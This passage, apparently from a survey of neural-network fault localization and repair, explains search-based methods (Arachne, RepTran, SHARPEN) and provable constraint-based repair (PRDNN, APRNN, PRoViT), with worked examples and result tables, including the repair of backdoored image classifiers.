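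Metallaxis needs mutants that behave like real faults, but changing a trained network may not produce them. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) made mutants from the corrected versions of 86 real bugs, some by changing the script or data and retraining, others by changing the trained network. They compared the inputs each mutant got wrong with those the buggy network got wrong. The retrained mutants matched more closely for 64 of the 86 bugs. Among changes to trained networks, removing, adding or duplicating a layer resembled the real bugs least, and deepmufl uses two of these three. Ghanbari and colleagues argue that mutants need not be realistic, because any change that disturbs the network can yield a score. That argument suits MUSE better than Metallaxis, which gives grounds for suspecting a layer only if that layer's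 mutants resemble the fault.

Randomness can also affect the results, though apparently not much for deepmufl. In *MuFF*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) trained the same digit classifier twice and inverted the activations of randomly chosen neurons in each copy. The two mutants' accuracies differed by 63 percentage points. Mutating a single trained network twice in this way still produced a gap of 44 points, so much of the variation may come from the choice of neurons. deepmufl avoids that choice by making fixed changes, and its results did not differ over three trainings of each buggy network.

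Only retraining a network with a layer changed can show that the layer was specified wrongly. Ghanbari and colleagues confirmed that the Stack Overflow fixes worked, so their benchmark identifies places where changing the script removes the problem. But in the 56 cases where MUSE ranked another layer first, nobody retrained the network with that layer changed. Some of those rankings may have pointed to a fix that would also have worked, as happened with the tools in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*.

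## Choosing suspicious weights and searching for better values

deepmufl changes a network only to rank its layers, and the developer then has to correct the training script and train again. Search-based repair skips the retraining. It ranks single weights, picks a small number of them and tries out new values until the network gets more of the failing inputs right. Later methods of this kind mostly build on Arachne, which Sohn and colleagues presented in 2019 and tested more thoroughly in a journal version in 2023.

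### How Arachne chooses weights

The journal version measures two things about each weight. *Gradient loss* is the rate at which the network's loss changes with the weight, ignoring the sign. *Forward impact* is how much the weight currently contributes to the output. For a weight w that carries the activation of neuron i to neuron j, the definitions are:

```
gradient loss  = | rate at which the loss changes with w |

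                  w × activation of i
forward impact = ------------------------------------ × rate at which the output
                  sum of such products for all           changes with j's activation
                  weights leading into j
```

The fraction is the weight's share of neuron j's total input. Suppose neuron i has an average activation of 2 and w is 0.5, so w contributes 1 to neuron j. If all the weights leading into j together contribute 4, the share is 0.25. If the output rises by 0.8 for each unit of j's activation, the forward impact is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

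Sohn and colleagues combine forward impact with gradient because a weight can strongly influence the output without being responsible for the misclassification. They suspect that a steep gradient is not enough on its own either, because a weight with little forward impact has to change a lot before the network's answer changes, and a large change is more likely to alter its answers on other inputs.

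Arachne computes each measure on the failing inputs and again on an equal number of randomly chosen passing inputs, then combines the results:

```
score = value on failing inputs / (1 + value on passing inputs)
```

Adding 1 prevents a division by zero, but it can also make the passing inputs almost irrelevant. For example, suppose two weights both have a gradient loss of 0.02 on failing inputs, but on passing inputs one has a gradient loss of 0.002 and the other has ten times that, 0.02. Their scores are 0.01996 and 0.01961, a difference of less than 2%. Sohn and colleagues do not report how large the values usually are, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

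Each weight now has two scores, and Arachne keeps the weights on the *Pareto front*, which are those that no other weight beats on both scores.

| Weight | Gradient score | Impact score | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | yes |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | yes |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | yes |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | no, B is higher on both |

With this rule, the developer does not have to decide how much each score should count or set a threshold like DeepFault's, but also cannot control how many weights the method selects. In Arachne's experiments, it selected about 8 to 14 on average, depending on the network.

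### Searching with differential evolution

Arachne then searches for new values for the selected weights and leaves the others unchanged. A candidate repair is a list of values, one for each selected weight. The search starts with 100 candidates, drawing the value for each weight at random from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the weights in that weight's layer.

The search method, differential evolution, improves the candidates over generations. For each candidate, it picks three others at random and adds a multiple of the difference between the second and third to the first. If their values for some weight are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 and the multiple is 0.5, the new value is 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5. The method uses each new value with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise keeps the old candidate's value. The result replaces the old candidate if it is at least as good.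 The search stops after 100 generations, or earlier if the best candidate has not changed for ten.

A fitness function decides how good a candidate is:

```
score of an input = 1                if the network gets it right
                  = 1 / (1 + loss)   if the network gets it wrong

fitness = sum of scores of passing inputs + α × sum of scores of failing inputs
```

A wrong answer with a loss of 3 scores 0.25 and one with a loss of 1 scores 0.5, so the score can show progress before any answer becomes correct. GenProg could only count passing tests. A correct answer always scores 1, so making the network more confident about inputs it already gets right doesn't raise the score.

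Sohn and colleagues usually set α to 10, which makes one repaired failure worth about as much as ten newly broken answers if the losses are similar. The repair tool for the median program used nearly the opposite weighting, with passing tests making up 99% of the score.

### Finding one altered weight

Researchers can plant a fault in a known place in a network, as they did in the programs with seeded faults in earlier sections. Sohn and colleagues added random noise to a randomly chosen weight until at least 0.1% of the test results changed. They then checked how highly Arachne ranked that weight, and repeated the experiment 30 times for each of three networks. One network classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10, one the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, and one German traffic signs.

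The table reports the area under the curve, which is the probability that the altered weight ranks above another weight picked at random. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

| Network | Test results changed by the fault | Arachne | Gradient loss alone | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.61% | 0.9947 | 0.9880 | 0.4810 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.17% | 0.9945 | 0.9237 | 0.4726 |
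| Traffic signs | 4.94% | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.4774 |

These scores are close to perfect, but the Fashion-MNIST network has 79,400 weights, which connect 784 pixels to 100 neurons and those neurons to ten outputs. If the ranking covers them all, a score of 0.9945 means that about 440 weights rank above the altered one on average, though a few bad runs may account for much of that. Arachne changes only about eight weights in this network, and the experiment does not show how often the altered one would be among them.

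The test was also easier than a real repair. The experimenters altered only weights with above-average gradients, which helps any method that ranks weights by gradient. They also note that ordinary misclassifications come from many weights acting together, so no single weight stands out as much.

### Repairing errors nobody planted

For ordinary errors, nobody knows which weights are the right ones to choose, so Sohn and colleagues compared the repairs that different selection methods led to. They randomly picked 10% of each network's misclassified test images and ran the same search on three sets of weights of about the same size, chosen by Arachne, by gradient loss alone and at random. The *repair rate* is the share of targeted failures that a repair corrects, and the *break rate* is the share of previously correct answers that it makes wrong. The figures are averages over 30 runs.

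| Network | Weights chosen by | Repair rate | Share of all errors corrected | Break rate | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Arachne | 10.8% | 7.4% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
| | gradient loss | 13.6% | 11.7% | 5.9% | −103.4 |
| | random | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% | +9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Arachne | 8.7% | 4.2% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| | gradient loss | 9.5% | 4.7% | 0.8% | −20.0 |
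| | random | 5.4% | 2.1% | 0.3% | −6.2 |
| Traffic signs | Arachne | 13.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% | +7.5 |
| | gradient loss | 10.7% | 6.8% | 0.8% | −8.1 |
| | random | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | +4.8 |

The Arachne paper gives the break rate on CIFAR-10 as 0.31% in the text and 3.1% in the table. The other figures show that the table is right. Before the repair, the network got 7,249 test images right and 2,751 wrong. Correcting 7.4% of the errors gains about 204 images, and breaking 3.1% of the correct answers loses about 225, so the network ends up slightly worse, as the last column shows. With a break rate of 0.31%, the network would have gained about 180 correct answers overall.

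On CIFAR-10, gradient loss alone repaired more errors than Arachne but also broke almost twice as many correct answers. Arachne's second measure therefore made the repair more cautious but not more powerful. The two methods were nearly equal on Fashion-MNIST, and traffic signs were the only case where Arachne both repaired more errors and broke fewer correct answers.

In the 2019 version, Sohn and colleagues reported that random selection repaired nothing and concluded that localization is necessary. The journal version supports a weaker conclusion, because eight randomly chosen weights repaired 5.4% of the targeted errors on Fashion-MNIST, more than half the share that Arachne's weights repaired.

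Randomly chosen errors are hard to repair because they have little in common. Arachne does much better on a single kind of error, such as one category that the network mistakes for another. There it corrected an average of 61.3% of the errors on new images, though often by making the network worse at recognising the other category. In the same experiment, Sohn and colleagues also applied ordinary training to only the weights that Arachne had chosen, which changed almost nothing. They suggest that gradient descent, which takes small steps downhill, gets stuck where differential evolution does not. A successful repair therefore depends on the search method as well as the choice of weights.

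Results on larger networks are weaker. When You and colleagues applied Arachne to general errors, with separate images for repair and testing, it corrected 12.7% of the test errors on MNIST, 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 0.34% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Methods that change selected neurons or weights lowered accuracy by 1.01% on average, while methods that retrain the whole network raised it by 0.17%.

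*ArchRepair* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared repairs of different sizes by choosing the neuron, layer or larger block with the steepest gradient on 100 failures and training only that part. The general accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network rose from 85.00% to 85.18% with the neuron trained, 85.16% with the layer and 85.19% with the block, so the choice among them made hardly any difference. Training the whole network raised accuracy to 85.73%.

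### RepTran: scoring neurons and weights in a transformer

*RepTran*, from July 2026, adapts Arachne to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass them through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different patches, and a feed-forward part, which consists of two layers of weights. RepTran changes weights only in the feed-forward part of the last block. In the 12-block network that the paper uses, the first layer of this part turns 768 numbers into the activations of 3,072 neurons, and the second turns those back into 768 numbers. The two layers have about 4.7 million weights in total.

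It first scores the neurons between the two layers. The score has two components:

- The *variance difference* starts from the neuron's variance and its covariances with all the other neurons, which measure how far their activations rise and fall together. RepTran adds up the sizes of these numbers once for correctly classified images and once for misclassified ones, then takes the difference between the totals, ignoring the sign.
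- The *mean activation* is the neuron's average activation on the misclassified images.

RepTran rescales both components to between 0 and 1 and multiplies them, so a neuron gets a high score only if both are high. It then multiplies each weight's forward impact and gradient loss by the score of the neuron the weight connects to, rescales the two products and averages them. RepTran then searches for new values for the 472 weights with the highest averages, again using differential evolution.

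The developers tested the two components by removing one at a time. Removing the mean activation made repairs significantly worse on one of their two datasets, while removing the variance difference had no significant effect on either. This is surprising, because only the variance difference compares failures with successes. The mean activation is also high for neurons that are strongly active on every image, a weakness that D* shared.

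RepTran's fitness function also differs from Arachne's in that it divides the sum for each group of inputs by the number of inputs in the group. With 20 failures, 9,000 successes and α at 10, one corrected failure offsets about 4,500 broken successes, if the losses are similar. Yet when the developers varied α between 1 and 10, neither the repair rate nor the break rate changed significantly.

### What RepTran repaired

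The developers trained one vision transformer on CIFAR-100, with 100 categories, and another on Tiny-ImageNet, with 200. Their accuracies were 91.18% and 86.34%, respectively. For each network, the developers built nine groups of related errors. Some groups contained images of one category that the network misclassified as one particular other category. Others contained all images wrongly assigned to a category, or all misclassified images of a category. RepTran used separate sets of images for repair and testing.

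| Method | Weights changed | Average repair rate | Average break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Random | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

RepTran had the highest repair rate in all 18 groups and also broke the most correct answers. Correct answers far outnumber the failures, so a small break rate can outweigh a large repair rate. For the most frequent confusion on CIFAR-100, RepTran corrected 20 of 21 test images and broke about 80 of the roughly 9,100 that the network had classified correctly. The new weights may also have corrected errors outside the group, which neither rate includes, so these figures do not show the net effect on accuracy.

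The groups are small, with 14 to 56 failures for the repair and 8 to 42 for the test. In a group of eight test images, each image accounts for 12.5 percentage points. Arachne repaired three images (37.5%) in one such group and none in another. The developers repeated each repair five times, which averages out the randomness of the search, but the test images stay the same. RepTran's advantage over randomly chosen weights is too large and consistent to be an accident of small groups, but differences of a few points between good methods are less reliable.

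### The same number of weights

In the table of average repair rates, RepTran selects 472 weights and Arachne only 11, so some of the difference may come from the number of weights. To test this, the developers built a variant of Arachne that ignores the Pareto front and selects as many weights as RepTran, ranking them by the average of forward impact and gradient loss. The next table gives the harmonic mean of the repair rate and the share of correct answers left intact. This mean is 1 if a repair corrects every targeted failure and leaves every correct answer intact.

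| Dataset | Weights changed | RepTran | Arachne variant | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 0.494 | 0.263 | 0.017 |
| | 236 | 0.910 | 0.853 | 0.097 |
| | 472 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.141 |
| | 944 | 0.909 | 0.921 | 0.254 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 11 | 0.430 | 0.313 | 0.005 |
| | 236 | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.118 |
| | 472 | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| | 944 | 0.819 | 0.822 | 0.276 |

When the methods changed the same number of weights, RepTran's repair rate was significantly higher in only one of the eight comparisons, with 11 weights on CIFAR-100. So most of the gap between 74.7% and 17.1% comes from changing more weights.

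The two methods also chose mostly different weights. The developers measured the overlap by dividing the number of weights on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was 0.13, which means that two lists of equal length share a little under a quarter of their weights. If the failure came from a particular set of weights and both methods had found it, their lists should have been much more alike. The shared weights might account for most of the repair, but nobody has repaired the network by changing only those weights or only the others.

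The comparison with PRoViT, a repair method designed for vision transformers, raises the question of whether choosing weights is necessary at all. In this experiment PRoViT could change the entire feed-forward part of the last block. One variant trains that part until the model classifies every image in the repair set correctly. On average, this variant's repair rate was 10% higher than RepTran's in relative terms, and it took 84% less time. Its break rate was 20% higher on average, but much of that came from one group, where it broke more than three times as many answers as RepTran. It broke fewer answers than RepTran in ten of the 18 groups.

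RepTran's developers attribute this variant's speed to overfitting the few images in the repair set. They also compared RepTran with two variants that solve for the new weights mathematically. Both were slower on average, and one ran out of time on five of the nine Tiny-ImageNet groups. RepTran did not produce clearly better answers than the trained variant. Its clearest advantage over that variant is that it changes 472 weights instead of millions, which matters if a developer wants a small patch.

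### SHARPEN: comparing an attacked network with a clean one

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, from April 2026, introduces a method called SHARPEN. Its main example is a *backdoor*, behaviour that an attacker inserts and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In one experiment, the trigger was a small square in the corner of a photograph, and the network labelled any photograph with the square "tench/goldfish".

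SHARPEN estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. Suppose neurons A and B together produce an output of 10, while A alone produces 4 and B alone produces 2. If A joins first, it adds 4 and B adds the remaining 6. If B joins first, it adds 2 and A adds 8. Each neuron's Shapley value is its average over both orders, which is 6 for A and 4 for B. The number of possible orders grows rapidly with the number of neurons, so SHARPEN uses an approximation called Deep SHAP, which compares the activations on an input with those on a set of reference images and needs only one backward pass through the network.

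The method runs Deep SHAP on the same triggered image in two networks, the attacked one and a clean one:

```
neuron's score = | contribution in attacked network − contribution in clean network |
layer's score  = average of these differences over the layer
```

SHARPEN picks the layers with the highest scores, then the top neurons within them. In a convolutional layer, it also finds the weights that contributed most to the suspicious activation. In the paper's worked example, a weight of 0.73 is multiplied by an input of 1.62 and contributes about 1.18, which makes it a candidate for repair.

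To find new values, SHARPEN uses an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. Arachne's search starts from random values, whereas this one starts from the original weights and draws random changes around them. After each round, it moves the centre of its distribution towards the changes that worked best. It also learns which weights should change together. If raising one weight helps only when another falls, later samples will tend to do both. The search minimises a sum of four terms:

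- how often the unwanted behaviour still occurs,
- how much accuracy the network has lost on normal inputs,
- how far its activations on the failing inputs are from the original network's activations on normal ones,
- how large the changes to the weights are.

To test the localization, the researchers ran the same repair on the highest-ranked neurons, on random ones and on the lowest-ranked ones, for each of three tasks. The first task was to remove a backdoor from a CIFAR-10 classifier. The second was to repair the same type of network against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters slightly so that the network misclassifies them. The third was to reduce racial unfairness in a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

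| Task | Measure of failure | Top-ranked neurons | Random neurons | Lowest-ranked neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | success rate of attack | −99.12% | −0.51% | −0.05% |
| Adversarial examples | success rate of attack | −95.00% | −0.48% | −0.66% |
| Racial unfairness | difference in predictions between groups | −90.80% | −36.36% | −16.67% |

Accuracy fell by no more than about 3% in any of these repairs. For the two attacks, only the top-ranked neurons were useful. On the fairness tasks, another search method reduced unfairness by 87% on average, compared with 78% for CMA-ES, but lowered accuracy somewhat more. The neurons that SHARPEN chose are therefore useful to more than one search method.

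The backdoor result is impressive, but it depends on having the clean network. The researchers trained a network normally for 100 rounds, then for ten more with triggered images added to the training set, so they could compare each neuron before and after the attack. A company that downloads a network with a hidden backdoor seldom has the clean version, and if it did, it could simply use that instead. The comparison would be more useful to a developer who kept older copies and discovered that the latest round of training had introduced a problem while improving the network in other ways.

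For the other two tasks, SHARPEN uses adversarial examples or discriminatory samples as failing inputs and changes the measure of failure accordingly. Its localization formulas still require two networks, but the paper does not identify the clean one. An ordinary classifier has no earlier version that was immune to adversarial examples, and a network that learned a bias from census data has no earlier unbiased version. Readers would need to know which network was used to apply the method to such failures or to interpret the 95.00% and 90.80%.

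### What beating random selection shows

Repairing randomly chosen neurons worked much better for fairness than for the attacks, and other research agrees. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022), which introduces a method that selects neurons by their causal influence, reports that optimising random neurons significantly improved fairness but had a smaller effect on safety requirements. One reason may be that SHARPEN's researchers and others measure unfairness as a difference between the predictions for two groups. A network that gives everyone the same answer has no unfairness by this measure, and many changes can move a network in that direction. Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025), in *FairFLRep*, adapt Arachne's approach to fairness and find that both the choice of weights and the search for new values need to take fairness into account.

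The result for random neurons thus indicates how common good repair sites are. If random neurons work well, the repair can be made in many places, and we learn little about any one place by fixing the failure there. If they fail, as they did on the backdoor, good sites are rare and a ranking that finds them is useful. *QNNRepair* (2023), which repairs networks whose weights have been rounded to save memory, found both situations. In one network, correcting 100 random neurons in a layer worked only slightly worse than correcting the 100 top-ranked ones. In another, repairing 30 random neurons reduced accuracy to 32.42%, although repairing the 30 top-ranked ones also did some harm.

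Random selection is a weak baseline for a method that ranks weights, because most weights in a large network barely affect the output. A method could beat it just by choosing influential weights, even if they had nothing to do with the failure. The forward impact in Arachne and RepTran and the mean activation in RepTran both favour such weights. RepTran's random weights also came from the same block as its chosen ones, so the experiment could not show whether another block would have been better to repair.

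A harder comparison would use equally influential weights chosen without looking at the failures being repaired. These could be the weights with the highest forward impact on passing inputs, or weights that a method selected for a different kind of error. If they worked as well, the method's ranking would have found weights that easily change the network's behavior, not weights connected with the failure. The experiments on Arachne, RepTran and SHARPEN did not include this control.

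Even a method that passed this test would have found a place to repair the network, not necessarily the origin of the failure, as with the weights that corrected the blurred dogs. SHARPEN's backdoor experiment comes closest to finding the origin because its scores compare the network before and after the attack. High-scoring neurons are those that the last ten rounds of training affected, directly or through the neurons that feed them. But about 90% of the images in those rounds were ordinary, and they could also have changed the network. The triggered images caused the backdoor, so a developer who repaired the neurons and then trained on the same images again would probably bring it back.

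## Solving for the weight change that satisfies the requirement

Arachne, RepTran and SHARPEN try out new weights and keep those that score well, so they cannot guarantee fixing any particular failure. Constraint-based repair treats the weights as unknowns and writes the required outputs as inequalities. A solver then looks for the smallest weight change that satisfies them all. The inequalities may cover a list of inputs or a whole region, such as every position of a second aircraft within some distance. Researchers call a repair provable when there is a proof that the repaired network meets the requirement.

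### A repair in the last layer

Solving for the weight change is easiest in the last layer. Suppose this layer receives two numbers from the previous layer and turns them into a score for each of two classes. For one input, the two numbers are (1, 2). The correct class, A, has weights (0.5, 0.2), and the wrong class, B, has weights (0.1, 0.6).

```
score of A = 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9
score of B = 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.3
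```

The network answers B. If the solver may change only A's weights, by d₁ and d₂, and A has to win by 0.1, then A's score must rise by at least 0.5:

```
1 × d₁ + 2 × d₂ ≥ 0.5
```

The second weight is multiplied by 2, so changing it affects the score twice as much as changing the first weight by the same amount. The shortest change therefore adds 0.1 to the first weight and 0.2 to the second. A's weights become (0.6, 0.4) and its score becomes 1.4, which is above 1.3.

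The repair also affects inputs that the requirement doesn't cover. The network used to classify (1, 1.5) correctly as B, with scores of 1.0 for B and 0.8 for A, but the repair raises A's score to 1.2, so A wins. The developer can add a constraint that B must still win on this input by 0.1, but the smallest change that meets both constraints is (−1.1, 0.8), about six times as long as the first. The network then classifies both inputs correctly but misclassifies (2, 1), where A used to win by 1.2 to 0.8 and now scores −0.2.

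The smallest change depends on how size is measured. By ordinary distance, it is (0.1, 0.2). Repair tools often minimise the sum of the changes or the largest single change instead, because the problem then remains a linear program, which solvers handle quickly even with many unknowns. Minimising the sum gives (0, 0.25), which changes one weight, and minimising the largest change gives roughly (0.17, 0.17), which changes both equally. All three repair the failure, so the list of changed weights partly reflects the developer's choice of measure.

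### Why earlier layers are harder

The constraint above is linear because each unknown is multiplied by a known number. If the repair may change two layers, unknowns multiply each other and the constraint is no longer linear. For example, a number x that passes through a weight u and then a weight v comes out as u × v × x. Changing u by a and v by b gives (u + a) × (v + b) × x, which contains the product a × b.

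Changing a single inner layer avoids such products, but neurons can still switch on or off as the weights change. For example, if a neuron receives the number 2, has a weight of 1 and adds a constant of −3, its sum is −1 and it outputs zero. Its output stays at zero until the weight reaches 1.5, then rises. A solver has to consider both cases for every such neuron. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that repairing even one layer is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

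In 2020, Goldberger, Katz and colleagues introduced minimal-modification repair, which uses a verifier, a program that proves or refutes properties of a network, to look for the smallest change to one layer that corrects a list of inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 13,350 weights and constants, the method could repair only three inputs even after running for a few days.

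*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extends the method to several layers with a tool called 3M-DNN. The tool cuts the network into two or more parts and chooses the values each part should pass to the next, so that each part becomes a single-layer problem. In the paper's toy network, the two classes score 11 and −11, but the second should score higher. The smallest single-layer repair changes an output weight from 1 to −1.21, a change of 2.21. 3M-DNN sets one early weight to zero and another output weight to 1.1, for a total change of 2.11. The tool tries different values at the cut until its time runs out, then returns the smallest repair it has found. That repair is guaranteed to correct the listed inputs, but a smaller one may exist.

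### Localizing first, then solving

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) uses fault localization to reduce the number of unknowns. To define correct behaviour for an inner layer, it first collects on/off patterns that many correctly classified inputs of a class share. A neuron is suspicious if its state on a failing input differs from the pattern. NNrepair then scores each weight leading into that neuron by the average size of its contribution to the neuron's input on failures, minus the same average on successes, and lets the solver change the highest-scoring weights.

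Usman and colleagues give an example in which inputs of class 0 switch the first of two neurons off and the second on. One misclassified input of this class switches both on. Changing one weight from −1.5 to −1.9 turns the first neuron off and corrects the answer. A second misclassified input already has the right pattern for its class, so this method has nothing to change in the inner layer. They correct that answer by raising a weight in the last layer from 1.5 to 1.6.

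NNrepair repairs the network once per class and combines the resulting "experts" by voting or by averaging their weight changes. After a last-layer repair, each expert is guaranteed to correctly classify the inputs given to the solver, which can be as few as five failures and five successes per class. An inner-layer repair only guarantees that those inputs match the pattern, which makes a correct answer likely. Neither guarantee carries over to the combined network, because the experts can disagree. The largest network had about 890,000 parameters, and the repair improved its ordinary accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points.

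### Freezing which neurons are on

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the on/off problem with a *decoupled network*. Their tool, PRDNN, makes two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and is used only to determine which neurons are on for each input. The second uses those on/off states to compute the output, and the solver changes one layer of this copy. The neuron with the constant of −3 stays off on that input whatever its new weight, and neurons that are on respond linearly to weight changes. Repairing any single layer is therefore a linear program, and PRDNN either finds the smallest change to that layer that satisfies the requirement or proves that no such change exists.

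Decoupling also allows repairs over infinitely many inputs. The network is linear within any part of the input space where no neuron switches, so its output at any point there lies between its outputs at the corners. PRDNN cuts the required region into such parts and writes constraints for all their corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur required a digit classifier to give the right answer along 100 lines, each running from a clean image to a foggy version of it, which gave 16,024 corner points. They could do this only for lines and flat slices, because finding the parts takes too much computation in more dimensions.

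The largest network tested was SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters. The solver corrected its classification of 752 photographs that commonly mislead image classifiers, taking under ten minutes for the best layer. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 and 15.4 for two runs of fine-tuning on the same 752 photographs. The repaired network is no longer a standard one, and it takes longer to run because it contains two copies of the network.

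Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) avoid the second copy in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Their tool, APRNN, adds constraints that keep each neuron on the same side of zero as at a chosen reference point. The solver can change the weights of one layer and the constants of that layer and all later ones, because constants are only added and so create no products of unknowns.

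APRNN needs one more step to repair a whole region of inputs. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes one number and must return between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3. Repairing only the endpoints gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.4 there, but the output at 2 is 0.532 because a neuron switches on between the endpoints. APRNN therefore first shifts the weights so that no neuron switches on or off inside the region. It then repairs the region's corners, which guarantees that every input between them also meets the requirement.

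The largest network APRNN repaired, VGG19, has 143.7 million parameters. Correcting 50 misclassified photographs lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.72 percentage points. PRDNN ran out of memory on the same task. For the collision-avoidance network, APRNN covered the entire valid input space with 27,600 pieces and took 102 seconds to find a repair that makes the network provably satisfy all five of its safety rules. After a smaller repair, the same network broke the rules in 0.60% of the roughly 284 million sampled situations where it had previously satisfied them.

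That network has only five inputs. A digit image has 784 pixels, and letting each one vary a little gives a region with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. APRNN handled a region where 16 pixels vary, which has 65,536 corners, in a little under four hours.

### What a guarantee is worth

Tao and colleagues compared provable repair methods on a three-layer digit classifier that had to classify 100 foggy images correctly. Every method succeeded on all 100. The table shows how each method affected results on other images, in percentage points.

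| Method | Accuracy lost on clean digits | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRNN | 1.28 | 31.53 | 5 s |
| PRDNN | 2.13 | 23.34 | 187 s |
| REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 490 s |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 | under 1 s |

The lookup table stores the 100 images with their correct answers and meets the requirement perfectly while leaving the network unchanged. A guarantee over listed inputs therefore does not show that anyone has repaired the cause of the failures, or even that the same failure won't occur on the next foggy image. The gain on held-out images also matters, and researchers have to measure it by testing, as they do for Arachne.

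*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) introduced REASSURE, which adds a small patch network that takes effect only in the region around a failing input where no neuron switches on or off. Inputs outside that region keep their old answers, which explains the zero in the first column, but the regions are so small that similar images fall outside them. Each patched region added 164,851 parameters to a classifier that had 89,610. With 500 patches, a nine-layer classifier grew from about 150,000 parameters to 318 million and took a minute to process one image. Tao and colleagues, who proposed a competing method, also found cases in which REASSURE returns an incorrect network without warning, for example when two inputs in the same region have conflicting requirements. These cases follow from how the patches work.

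### Transformers and recent work

Transformers commonly use a smooth activation function called GELU, which has fewer linear stretches for APRNN to use. When Tao and colleagues repaired a small GELU classifier on 100 foggy digits, its accuracy on clean digits fell by 42 percentage points.

*Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, returns to the last layer, where the problem is linear regardless of what the earlier layers do. Its tool, PRoViT, also changes only the weights of classes that occur in the repair set. In the example above, it would change only A's weights. For 700 images, restricting the weights this way cut the solving time from 28,115 seconds to 261.

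PRoViT repaired ViT-L/32, a vision transformer with 1,000 classes, so that it correctly classified 10,000 weather-damaged images from 20 of those classes. Solving the linear program alone lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.02 points and raised accuracy on other damaged images of the 20 classes by 31.7 points. Training the last layer for one round before solving increased the gain to 37.8 points and the loss to 0.74. The guarantee covers only the 10,000 repaired images. By contrast, training all layers until they classified the repair set correctly lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 76.8 points, nearly all the accuracy the network had, even with a repair set of only 2,000 images.

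*WARP* (2026) extends the guarantee to inner layers of language transformers. In four configurations, it corrected every input in the repair set and preserved every answer in a second set meant to stay unchanged. A light form of training on the same layer corrected between 45.5% and 91.9% of the failures. On a dataset of positive and negative sentences, however, WARP was less accurate on general inputs than the light training, so the guarantee again had a drawback.

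Other recent work applies repair to different requirements. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) requires fair treatment over a whole set of inputs and uses an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) requires a network that steers a physical system to be safe and uses a verifier to guide the repair.

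A developer may also want to limit the number of weights that change. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) asks whether changing at most k weights can make a network behave correctly over an entire region. Even if someone guesses the right weights and values, they still have to check every input in the region. The paper places the problem in a class believed to be harder than NP and conjectures that it is among the hardest problems in that class. A solution would also localize the fault, since it would identify a small set of weights to change. The provable tools above all avoid this problem by choosing the layer in advance.

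### The same failures repaired at different layers

The developer chooses the layer in advance, so a solver can try to correct the same failures by changing different layers. Sotoudeh and Thakur did this with ten layers of SqueezeNet. For 100, 200 and 400 photographs, the solver found a repair in every layer. For all 752, it found a repair in seven layers, ran out of time on one, and proved that changing either of the other two alone could not correct the failures.

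The solver succeeded in all ten layers, although it might have been expected to succeed in only one if the failures were located there. This is less surprising given the number of unknowns. With nine classes, 400 photographs give 3,200 inequalities, while an average layer of this network has about 40,000 adjustable parameters, so it can probably satisfy almost any list of 400 labels. A developer could check this by requiring arbitrary labels for the same photographs. If the same layers could satisfy those too, their success with the correct labels would not show where the failures came from.

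Repairing early layers of SqueezeNet often reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs much more than repairing late ones did. The next table compares repairs of the same failures in an inner layer and in the last layer, from two further experiments. All figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points. PRDNN's are for the 100 lines of digits, and NNrepair's are for backdoored networks and for adversarial examples.

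| Tool and failure | Layer changed | Held-out inputs of the failing kind | Ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, foggy digits | inner | +42.9 | −2.4 |
| | last | +46.0 | −5.9 |
| NNrepair, backdoor, MNIST | inner | +1.81 | −0.01 |
| | last | +45.56 | −3.11 |
| NNrepair, backdoor, CIFAR-10 | inner | +0.81 | +0.02 |
| | last | +3.77 | −0.61 |
| NNrepair, adversarial, MNIST | inner | +3.87 | −4.15 |
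| | last | +10.40 | −3.14 |
| NNrepair, adversarial, CIFAR-10 | inner | +0.34 | −0.07 |
| | last | +0.27 | −0.27 |

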